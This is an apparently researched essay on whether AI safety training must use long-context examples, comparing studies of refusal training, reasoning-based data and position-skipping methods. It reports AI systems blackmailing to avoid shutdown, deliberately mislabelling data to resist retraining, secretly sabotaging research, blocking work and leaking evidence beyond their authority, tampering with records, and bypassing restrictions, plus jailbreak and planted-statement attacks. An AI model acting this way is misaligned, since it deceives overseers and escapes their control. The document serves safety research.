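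The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the length. HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and the stripped version of LongSafety are all short, but only the stripped version of LongSafety, whose questions closely resemble those in the test, produced a large improvement. A developer who found that ordinary safety data failed at long lengths might therefore conclude that longer examples were necessary, even though different short ones would have produced much of the improvement.

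The experiment has no condition with general long data alone, so it can't show how much of the short version's gain came from the safety questions. The results with HH-RLHF and BeaverTails suggest that general long data adds little, since those mixtures changed the scores by −0.6 to 3.2 points. But the safety data in them could have hidden a larger effect. If general long data alone raised Llama's score by 3 points, the short questions would account for about half of the remaining gain.

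In the last row of the table, long safety examples alone did no better for Llama than short safety examples combined with general long data, but for Qwen they did better than any mixture. So whether general long-context training can replace long safety examples depends on the model.

More than half of Llama's gain from long contexts came from one task, many-shot jailbreaking, where it scored 41 with the short version and 66 with the full one. The ten tasks count equally, so this difference accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1 points between the two versions' overall scores. The researchers shortened these examples by keeping only the final conversation, which removed the bad precedents that make the attack work, so the model had little chance to learn to resist them. But a training example could include some precedents without being very long, since the shortest test case for this attack has fewer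 than 3,000 words.

Qwen's result is better evidence that length itself helps. Qwen scored 85 on many-shot jailbreaking with the full version and 82 with the short one, so that task contributes almost nothing to the gap. The full version's advantage came from questions about documents, on which it scored about 8 points higher. On tasks with planted statements, however, it scored 7 points lower than the short version, and both scored below the untrained model.

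Long examples helped more than short ones even on short prompts. On SALAD-Bench, a short-context test using harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, Llama scored 5.9 before training, 13.8 after training on the short version and 33.7 after training on the full one. Qwen's scores were 7.3, 14.7 and 35.7. This is a practical reason to include the contexts, but familiarity with long inputs can't explain an advantage on short ones. The contexts may have made the examples more varied or difficult, which would help at any length.

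### Testing beyond the training length

Huang and colleagues also claim that their training generalizes somewhat to longer contexts. They trained the models on up to 32,000 tokens and found gains on tests with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. If the claim is right, it supports training on longer contexts but weakens the case for training at the full deployment length, since a model could learn at a quarter of that length.

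The test is less demanding than its limits of up to 128,000 tokens suggest, because most inputs are much shorter. The inputs average 41,900 tokens, and a few very long crime novels pull that average up. About 57 percent of the questions fit within 32,000 tokens, so they are identical in all three tests. Only 29 percent exceed 64,000 tokens, and between 5 and 6 percent exceed 128,000.

Llama 3.1 8B's gain fell from 7.4 points to 1.4 as the limit rose. Since 57 percent of the inputs stayed the same, the fall must come from the longer 43 percent, where the gain would have to drop by about 14 points. If training had helped equally with shorter and longer inputs in the first test, the trained model would be about 6.5 points less safe than the untrained model on the longer inputs at 128,000 tokens. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark averages over tasks rather than questions, but it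 shows that a small average gain can conceal a loss on longer inputs.

The gain shrank mainly because the untrained Llama improved from 43.2 to 49.3. The trained Llama stayed about as safe overall, scoring 50.6, 52.2 and 50.7 at the three limits. Cutting text from the middle may have caused part of the untrained model's improvement, since it can remove a planted statement, which the model then can't identify and reject. But the untrained versions of the other five models didn't improve in the same way, so this is at best a partial explanation.

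The evidence of length generalization is stronger for Qwen2.5 7B, whose gain stayed at 15 points throughout. If the benefit had disappeared on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens, the average gain would have dropped by about 4 points when the limit rose to 128,000. The gains of both InternLM models also stayed fairly steady, and those of the two smallest models grew. Five of the six results therefore give some support to length generalization, and Llama 3.1 8B is the exception.

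Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with higher caps on the length of training examples. Its safety score rose from 50.6 with a cap of 32,000 tokens to 51.9 with 64,000 and 56.9 with 128,000. These scores come from the test with inputs of at most 32,000 tokens, so they show that longer training examples improved safety on inputs of moderate length, but they don't show whether such examples were necessary for safety at 128,000 tokens.

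The higher caps may have helped by keeping more training examples intact. A third of the lengths chosen for planted statements exceed 32,000 tokens. If the researchers shortened these examples by cutting out the middle, as they did in testing, many would have lost the statement that the response was about. However, the highest cap lowered Llama's score on short prompts. On SALAD-Bench, it scored 27.6 with the lowest cap, 34.9 with the middle one and 17.7 with the highest.

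### Training at OpenAI

LongSafety tests small models on documents and conversations. For agents, the closest evidence is OpenAI's July 2026 finding that a model trained to remember instructions over long rollouts also stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI did this work after the model, during internal use, got around technical restrictions to finish its tasks.

OpenAI didn't disclose how long the rollouts were, what the training examples contained, which training method it used, how it measured alignment, or how much longer the model stayed aligned. Without these details, no one outside the company can judge the size of the effect or reproduce it. The result is still more relevant than most published experiments because it comes from a leading developer working with a model built for very long tasks.

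The finding also supports only part of the argument. OpenAI saw a problem that worsened with length and fixed it with training aimed at long rollouts, as supporters of full-length training would recommend. But OpenAI describes what it trained as a capability, namely remembering instructions. If better memory was enough to keep the model aligned, then some long-context failures come from losing track of a rule, and general long-context skill can prevent them. Better memory may help less when a model has to recognize a harmful request that no earlier instruction mentions.

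A rollout of several million tokens may consist of many shorter contexts joined by summaries. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said that its models have traditionally summarized their work when the context window fills during a long session. Training a model to remember instructions could therefore mean training it to carry them from one summary to the next, which would not require examples as long as the whole rollout.

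OpenAI says evaluations should reflect how long rollouts run in real deployment. It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that a model that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. The reasoning is the same as in the argument from the training distribution, but OpenAI applies it to testing and doesn't say that safety training must always match deployment in length.

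OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its model was over 95 percent reliable in long conversations, but it didn't say whether the training conversations were long, so the result may not support training at full length. OpenAI described the training only in very general terms, saying that clinicians helped define good and bad responses and wrote ideal answers, and that it then trained the model further and changed some product features.

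The same update also improved results on tests not specific to long conversations. OpenAI found that compliance with its policies rose from 77 to 91 percent on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that safe responses to requests for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5 to 89 percent, but gives no separate results for long conversations. Training on long conversations could explain the gains on both kinds of test, but so could better short examples whose effect carried over to long conversations.

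The system card for GPT-6 Astra leaves the same uncertainty, because OpenAI credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks but doesn't give the lengths used in training. In describing how it taught the model values, OpenAI emphasizes a large and varied set of examples, which it hopes will produce judgment that generalizes to new situations.

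## The case that short training carries over

OpenAI hopes that varied examples will produce general judgment, and that possibility is also the main reason to doubt that safety training needs long examples. A model trained on refusals may learn only to refuse those kinds of requests, and then an unfamiliar input, such as a very long one, may not trigger a refusal. Or it may learn why refusing was right and what kind of assistant would refuse. It should then act on the same reasons in settings that its training data never showed, and the length of the examples should matter much less.

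Dilution may also affect learned values less than it affects written instructions, because the model has those values in its weights and doesn't have to find them in its context. It still has to detect what makes a request harmful, though, and that information may be deep in a long document.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic's early experience counts against the simplest version of this argument. When working as agents in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This training had worked well enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents.

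The team suspects that when a model faces a situation its safety training doesn't cover, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A long context might have a similar effect if it no longer resembles the chats that taught the model its character, but the team didn't test this.

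Instead, they looked for training data that would carry over better. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
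| Near-copies of the test, with better-reasoned responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training scenarios were near-copies of the test, and each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical option. Training on them reduced the rate of misbehaviour by only a third.

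To get better-reasoned responses, the researchers added instructions while generating the data and removed them before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones often ignored the chance to misbehave. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

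The advice data is the most relevant to short training. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the approval rule may exist, and suggests ways to speed up decisions without weakening oversight. The exchange is under 1,000 words and involves no tools. Yet 3 million tokens of such chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, about 28 times as much data.

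This result depended on how the team produced the answers. Claude drafted and revised each user message, then wrote an answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended values. Skipping the revision of the user's message raised the rate of misbehaviour to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19 percent, barely better than no training. Short advice chats were therefore not enough by themselves. The rewrite may have improved the answers in several ways, so the ablation shows that their quality mattered, but not that the reasons in them were the cause.

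The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training on near-copies of the test helped much less outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Likewise, a developer who trains on full-length examples that closely resemble a long-context safety test may improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

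Even training on text that isn't in chat form can help. When the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that making the training setting more like deployment helps. They took reinforcement learning examples in which a user makes a harmful request, then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. Mixing in these examples made the model improve somewhat faster on the agent tests. The team changed the tools and system prompts together, so the tool definitions may not account for all of the improvement. Still,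 the result suggests that adding a few features of the deployment setting to training examples can help, even without reproducing the whole setting.

### Teaching the principles first

A model might learn the reasons for a behaviour more reliably if training covers them before any examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the behaviour.

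In a toy experiment, the researchers gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, which covered only the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the examples were the same, the difference in how the models generalized came from the explanations.

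In the safety experiment, the model was fine-tuned on single-turn conversations, each with one user message and one reply. The test put the model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
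| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Single-turn examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then single-turn examples | 5% | 7% |

Models first trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same level of safety. But with enough short examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and its harmful behaviour on this test fell close to zero.

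Li and colleagues also compared specs that listed only rules with specs that explained them. After training on the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B justified harmful actions by reinterpreting its own safety policies in 20 percent of cases. Adding explanations cut this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12 percent. This supports the idea that explaining a rule helps a model apply it correctly in situations the rule doesn't cover.

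These models had received other fine-tuning besides the short conversations. In a comment on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the team ran the email tests on models that had already learned to follow instructions, because it wanted to see whether the method would help production models.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar effect across a wider range of tests. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice chats like Anthropic's, and the model improved on all four of their safety tests, by amounts they describe as mild to significant. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client tried over several turns to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditor adapted its approach over five turns to try to make the model violate a stated trait. The other two tests involved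 tools.

Training on documents was less reliable. It helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's capabilities. The team also warns that training on the short chats sometimes made the model worse at using tools, because none of the chats contained a tool call, and that agent tests can wrongly score this as refusal. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data reduced this problem.

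### Evidence from capability training

Developers have published more about how fine-tuning on short examples affects long-context capability than about how it affects safety. The earliest evidence dates from 2024 and concerns models now several generations old, but it includes experiments that have no equivalent yet in safety research.

The table shows how long the fine-tuning examples were for four sets of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's approach, and *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach Alibaba's Qwen team took for its million-token models. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) presents ProLong, a research model, and *Instella* (2025) covers a family of fully open models.

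| Model | Context window | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 846 tokens on average, with 0.11% long examples | Short examples only |
| ProLong | 512,000 | 1,200 tokens on average, 4,100 at most | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1M | 1 million | Up to 32,768 tokens, then a mixture of up to 262,144 | Up to 8,192 tokens |
| Instella's long-context model | 128,000 | Mixture of short examples and examples of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Up to 2,000 tokens |

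All three models that used preference optimization did well with short examples. Meta found that these examples did not harm Llama 3's long-context performance. The Qwen team found that scores improved on LongBench-Chat, which asks open-ended questions about inputs of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.32 to 8.08 out of 10, and its 14-billion-parameter model from 8.56 to 8.76. Instella's long-context scores also rose, as Apertus 1.5's did.

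LongBench-Chat measures answer quality, which is closer to safety than the ability to find a planted fact, but it doesn't measure refusals. The reports show that short preference examples help, or at least do no harm, but none compares them with long ones, which might have helped more. The Qwen team didn't try long ones because, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), reinforcement learning on long tasks was expensive and few reward models (models that score responses during training) could judge long tasks well.

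Whether short preference training works also seems to depend on the supervised fine-tuning before it. Meta reports that it worked as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long-context tasks, and suspects that it did little damage because it involved fewer training steps than supervised fine-tuning. Meta also found that supervised fine-tuning on short examples alone caused significant losses in long-context capability. Adding synthetic long examples, at about 0.1 percent of the data, gave the best balance between short and long tasks.

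Llama 3's long examples made up only 0.11 percent of the examples but contained about 5 percent of the tokens, because they averaged 38,136 tokens each, about 45 times the overall average. These figures cover only the data meant to make Llama 3 helpful. Meta's safety training was separate, and it included training the model to resist harmful examples placed in the context.

Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about supervised fine-tuning, finding that short examples alone worked better than a mix of short and long ones. They first trained ProLong on 40 billion tokens of text in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens, then fine-tuned it on ordinary short chats. Its average score on tests of 32,000 to 512,000 tokens was 55.7. The score fell to 54.1 when synthetic long examples made up 1 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, and to 43.3 when they made up half. Using a stronger model to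 write the long examples didn't change the result.

They offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier work. Other models may have had too little long-context training beforehand, and long fine-tuning examples made up for it. Or Meta's much larger set of short examples may have eroded long-context skills unless a few long examples were mixed in. If the second explanation is right, the amount of short training is itself a risk. But *Instella* reports that synthetic long examples notably improved long-context performance, so the quality or type of the examples may matter as well.

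A developer can teach a model preferences with short examples if the model already handles long text well and the training doesn't damage that ability. It is less clear whether this applies to refusals, which depend on noticing particular content and not just on writing a good answer.

Training on long data can also carry over to short tasks. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same ProLong base model on two short datasets and three long ones, using a billion tokens each time. On nine short-context tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense, the models trained on long data averaged between 57.8 and 58.3, while those trained on short data averaged 53.4 and 57.5. The better short dataset was less than a point behind, and the datasets differed in content as well as length, so the advantage of long data is modest and may not come from length.

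A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues showed a possible drawback of training only on long documents. They gave the models a false statement, for example that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA, and then asked whether the city was in China. The model trained on short chats answered correctly 99.8 percent of the time, and the model trained on long documents 50 percent of the time. Mixing short and long data reduced this bias toward the supplied text. If the same bias applied to safety, a model trained only on long documents might be more easily misled by false claims or hidden instructions in its context. But the long dataset teaches models to answer from supplied documents, so it might have had this effect at any length.

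### A change of task is not a change of length

The safety experiments support length generalization only indirectly, because they changed the type of task and not the number of tokens. Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice and tested on agentic tasks. Li and colleagues trained on single replies and tested on email work, which they describe as involving "long-context tool use" without reporting how many tokens it contained.

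Anthropic's tests were probably short by current standards. The 10,000 near-copies contained about 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 each. If the test scenarios were of similar length, they would have filled about 0.3 percent of a million-token window and would fit comfortably within the lengths that developers already use for fine-tuning.

A supporter of short training could reply that moving from chat to autonomous work is a bigger change than adding text, so values that survive the first should survive the second. But the two changes can cause different failures. An agent in a short scenario can see all the relevant facts and has to decide what to do about them, while an agent with 500,000 tokens of history may have the right values and still overlook the one message that shows its task is harmful. Good values would also help little if the model continued a bad precedent set by hundreds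 of earlier turns.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of training examples with and without their long contexts is a more direct test, and there the short examples produced a little under two-thirds of the improvement that the full-length ones did. A better test would be to run Anthropic's advice-trained model and the original on the same scenarios with increasing amounts of padding. Short training would have carried over if the advice-trained model kept its advantage at several hundred thousand tokens, but not if the two models converged.

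### Failures that remain

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original tests of agent misbehaviour. Newer scenarios still produce failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from six developers in simulated workplaces. They searched for scenarios that would cause failures and often adapted them to particular models, so their results show which failures are possible but don't measure typical failure rates or rank the models fairly.

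One of these failures can't be due to length, because it occurs in a single exchange. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, for example to help maintain a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4 percent. When the prompt said developers would instead train away the behaviour labelled "compliant", the error rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 percent.

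Longer training examples would not obviously help with this. In their reasoning, the models often acknowledged that the transcript showed a refusal, then chose the false label to protect behaviour they considered right. GPT-5.5 made the same error only 11.1 percent of the time, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A value did carry over to a new setting, but it led the models to deceive their operator. Training that teaches a model to care about reasons therefore also has to teach it how to object, in this case by declining to give a label.

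Another scenario tested whether models would secretly sabotage research they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team it had done so. Its openness carried over better than its respect for the limits of its authority.

Failures in longer tasks are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic, found evidence that the company was overstating a safety result. The model raised the matter internally and at first accepted the leadership's decision. After a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared, it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question that would expose the problem. She posted the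 question in a channel shared with researchers at other labs. The model's behaviour changed during the task, but so did the facts available to it, so the change may have had nothing to do with length.

The fraud scenario comes closest to the problem that concerns supporters of full-length training. The founder of a startup that was closing asked the model to tell investors how much money they would get back. The files recorded a $35,000 payment to the founder and included a lawyer's instruction not to send any figures without approval. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices to 11 investors and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. It refused only when the founder asked it to falsify the board's minutes. In other runs, it recognized the fraud and declined to help. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, one for Claude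 Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 evidently had values that could lead it to refuse, but it didn't always connect the facts that called for refusal, and those facts would be harder to connect in a longer set of files.

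## The case for simulating length with short examples

A model can learn the right values from short examples and still overlook an important fact far back in its context. Full-length training would give it practice in using such facts, but long examples are hard to write and take a lot of compute to process. Some researchers therefore try to provide much of that practice with short text, using two methods. The first, skipped positions, leaves gaps in a short example's position indices. The second, short-to-long preference, treats the model's response to a short excerpt as the standard for its response to the full text.

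Researchers developed both methods to improve capabilities such as answering questions about long documents. No published study appears to have tested whether either one preserves refusals in long contexts. The case for using them in safety training rests on how they work, their capability results, and experiments with similar methods on short jailbreaks.

### Skipped positions

Rotary position encoding depends only on the difference between token indices, so a developer can create a large distance by renumbering tokens, without adding text. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used this to extend the context window of the first Llama model. The method split each 2,048-token training sequence into two chunks, numbered the tokens within each chunk consecutively, and added a random offset to the second chunk's indices. The split and the offset changed with every example, so training could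 cover all distances up to the target length.

A model trained this way for a 16,000-token window predicted long government reports almost as well as one trained on real 16,000-token sequences, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.60 compared with 4.59. An older method, which scattered the indices of individual tokens and left gaps throughout, had a perplexity of 15.16. Zhu and colleagues extended the window to as many as 128,000 tokens, but predicting text at a given length is easier than carrying out tasks at that length.

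In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning on conversations, in a method they called SkipAlign. It treats each instruction and each response as a block and shifts all the indices in a block by the same amount:

new positions of block i = old positions + uᵢ, where uᵢ = uᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the skip before block i, and it is zero if the method leaves no gap there. Otherwise, the method draws sᵢ uniformly at random from the whole numbers between 1 and L − m − uᵢ₋₁, where L is the length to simulate and m is the real length of the conversation. This upper limit keeps the last token within L. Because the shifts add up, the blocks stay in order and never overlap. Wu and colleagues set L to 100,000 and left gaps at half of the permitted places.

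The experiments compared three rules for where gaps may go. Skip-All allows them before any block, Skip-Inner only between an instruction and its response, and Skip-Outer only between one exchange and the next.

### A refusal stretched to 90,000 tokens

Suppose a user says they want to get rid of a neighbour's dog, and the assistant suggests talking to the neighbour. The user then asks how much chocolate would kill a dog of that size, and the assistant refuses to answer. The refusal depends on the first exchange, because a worried owner might ask the same question. The conversation is 600 tokens long, and SkipAlign inserts a randomly drawn skip of 89,600 positions before the second exchange.

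| Block | Original positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions the dog | 0–199 | 0–199 |
| Assistant suggests a conversation | 200–399 | 200–399 |
| User asks about chocolate | 400–479 | 90,000–90,079 |
| Assistant declines | 480–599 | 90,080–90,199 |

Before the shift, all tokens are less than 600 positions apart. Afterwards, tokens in the same exchange are still less than 400 positions apart, but tokens in different exchanges are 89,601 to 90,199 apart. To predict the refusal, the model now has to use a fact from about 90,000 positions earlier. This example has no distances from 400 to 89,600, but other skips would produce them. With 1,000 such conversations and random skips, each distance up to 100,000 would appear in about six conversations on average.

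However, the gap contains no tokens, so the refusal's last token still divides its attention among only 600 positions. If one token in the user's first message has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0, that token receives about 20 percent of the attention. In a real context of 90,200 tokens, the same scores would give it 0.16 percent. Its score would have to rise to about 10 to keep the 20 percent, and the renumbered example doesn't train the model to raise it.

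Skipped positions therefore simulate distance but not dilution. They also leave out the content that could fill the gap, such as misleading facts, instructions from an attacker, or earlier replies that set a bad precedent. They work only if the model uses position indices, so renumbering tokens would have no effect on Solar Open 2, which has no position encoding.

### Results with skipped positions

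Wu and colleagues tested SkipAlign on LongBench, a set of tasks that includes answering questions, summarizing and completing code. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations and with fine-tuning on unrelated conversations joined into longer sequences. Joining adds real text that competes for attention, but a response never depends on anything more than 4,096 tokens back. The table gives average scores.

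| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B | Yi 6B 200K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary | 41.5 | 43.7 |
| Conversations joined to 16,000 tokens | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Conversations joined to 50,000 tokens | 43.6 | Not reported |
| SkipAlign | 44.1 | 45.3 |

SkipAlign improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.6 for Yi, which already had a 200,000-token window. Wu and colleagues conclude that long-range dependencies matter more than the length of the examples. The LongBench evidence for this is thin, since training on conversations joined to 50,000 tokens worked almost as well for Llama. A retrieval test gives it more support, because Llama found planted facts at up to about 28,000 tokens after SkipAlign, compared with about 20,000 after training on the joined conversations.

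Neither test shows that the method works at the length it simulates. Wu and colleagues capped LongBench inputs at 16,000 tokens, and in the retrieval test Llama began to fail at lengths far below the 100,000 positions used in training.

The gains also depended on the task. Llama's score on questions about a single document rose from 31.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 38.6 with SkipAlign, but its score on summaries barely changed. Wu and colleagues explain that a summary draws on information spread throughout a text, which is hard to imitate by moving a few blocks apart. If the same holds for safety, skipped positions might help a model detect one harmful passage but do little to help it detect a harmful purpose spread across many files.

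Refusals make it hard to choose a rule. Yi scored 45.3 with Skip-Outer and 45.1 with Skip-All, but only 42.4 with Skip-Inner, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Safety examples often consist of one request and one refusal, so Skip-Outer has no second exchange to move and can't create a new distance. Skip-Inner can, but it separates the request from its response, which seems to damage the model.

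The distance between request and response may still matter for safety. Lu and colleagues describe two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B followed a harmful instruction placed before a long document but responded safely when it came after the document. The amount of text was the same in both positions, so dilution alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But two selected cases are weak evidence, and moving the instruction changes more than its distance from the response.

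One way around the problem would be to put a safety rule in the system prompt, near position 0, and shift the request and refusal together to distant positions. The model would then practise applying a distant rule while each request stayed next to its response. This would suit agents that must follow a developer's instructions for a long time, but it wouldn't help a model recognize harm that no rule mentions. Simulating length may also make a model slightly worse at short tasks. With SkipAlign, Yi scored about 2 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on tests of reasoning, coding and languages other than English, though it scored slightly higher on general knowledge.

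In *LOGO*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) combined skipped positions with preference optimization. They built each context from 16 chunks of 512 tokens and left gaps in the position numbering between chunks. They generated a preferred response by giving the model only the chunks relevant to a question, and two rejected responses by giving it irrelevant chunks or a mixture. They then trained the model to favor the preferred response in a context with both kinds of chunk, so it had to ignore up to a few thousand tokens of real distracting text.

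Tang and colleagues report that 16 hours of training on eight GPUs brought a version of Llama 3 8B with an 80,000-token window close to GPT-4 on long-context tasks. A safety version of this training could generate the preferred response with the chunk that reveals the harm and the rejected responses without it. The model would then learn to avoid the answers it gives when it misses the evidence.

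### Preferring the response to a short excerpt

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, start from the observation that a model usually answers better when it sees only the relevant part of a document. They use this to produce training data without human labels:

1. Take a document of more than 64,000 tokens and cut out an excerpt of up to 32,000.
2. Have the model write an instruction based on the excerpt.
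3. Have the model respond twice, once with the excerpt and once with the whole document.
4. Train the model, with the whole document in its context, to prefer the response it gave to the excerpt.

Let S be the excerpt with the instruction, L the whole document with the instruction, and y_S and y_L the two responses. The loss to minimize is:

−log σ( β log [π(y_S | L) / π₀(y_S | S)] − β log [π(y_L | L) / π₀(y_L | S)] )

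Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. The loss falls as y_S becomes more likely and y_L less likely in the long context.

This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization, with one change. In ordinary DPO, the original model would also read the whole document. Chen and colleagues give it the excerpt instead, because they want to change how the model behaves on long text. They also add some ordinary training on predicting the long text, to keep the process stable.

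LongPO first trained Mistral 7B on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The improved model then generated its own data for two more rounds, at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. On ∞Bench, a test with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, Mistral's average score rose from 13.8 to 39.3 after the first round and 41.2 after the third. With the same data at 128,000 tokens, ordinary DPO reached 25.6 and supervised fine-tuning reached 30.0. LongPO also preserved Mistral's scores on short tasks, while the other two methods lowered them.

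The results were less consistent on LongBench-Chat. Mistral's score rose from 4.1 to 5.8 out of 10 over the three rounds, but the score for Qwen2.5 7B, trained only at 128,000 tokens, stayed at about 5.8.

LongPO reproduces much more of a long context than skipping positions does. The model reads real long documents, so training includes both large distances and dilution. Only the preferred response comes from short text. This avoids the work of writing long examples, but not the compute needed to process them.

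To apply the method to refusals, a developer could give the model a harmful request by itself and record the refusal, then put the same request among 200,000 tokens of court records. If the model complied there, the two responses would form a training pair. The developer could do the same with harmless requests. If the model answered a question in a short context but declined it in a long one, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Eliav's test, training would favour the answer. The method could therefore correct both unsafe compliance and needless refusal, provided the model's short-context judgment was right.

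Chen and colleagues did not include refusals in this way, and they filtered out responses they describe as "censored", which probably included refusals. Their results therefore show how well the method transfers helpful answers, and their training could even have made refusals less likely.

### Aligning rewards across lengths

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, divide the problem into learning which response is better in a short context and making that judgment independent of length. Their loss has a term for each:

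loss = preference loss on the short context + α × | r(short, y⁺) − r(long, y⁺) |

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and r is its reward, which in this kind of training is a function of the probability the model gives the response. The number α weights the second term. For DPO, the difference inside the bars is β log π(y⁺ | short) − β log π(y⁺ | long).

The gap between the rewards of a good and a bad response in a long context equals the gap in the short context, plus any change the extra text causes in each reward. If the extra text changes neither reward, a preference learned on short text also holds on long text. Sun and colleagues use this idea to derive an upper limit on the long-context loss. In practice they align only the preferred response, which gave better results than aligning both and lets the model process the long text only once per example.

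Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 when the harmful request stands alone and 0.3 when the request follows a long document. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × ln(0.9 / 0.3), or about 0.11, and training reduces it by bringing the two probabilities closer together. But the difference would also be small if the model refused equally rarely at both lengths. The short-context preference loss prevents this by making refusals more likely than compliance when the request stands alone.

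Sun and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Each question had a short context containing the relevant documents and a long one that added unrelated documents. The short contexts averaged 1,100 tokens and the long ones 7,500. For each question, they sampled 32 responses to the short context, then chose a correct one as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. RULER is a set of synthetic tasks, and LongBench v2 is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions.

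| Training | LongBench questions | RULER questions, 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | LongBench v2, texts over 128,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 26.1 |
| DPO on short contexts | 43.2 | 56.6 | 22.8 |
| DPO on long contexts | 46.9 | 62.2 | 27.6 |
| LongPO on the same questions | 43.7 | 52.2 | 23.7 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.0 |

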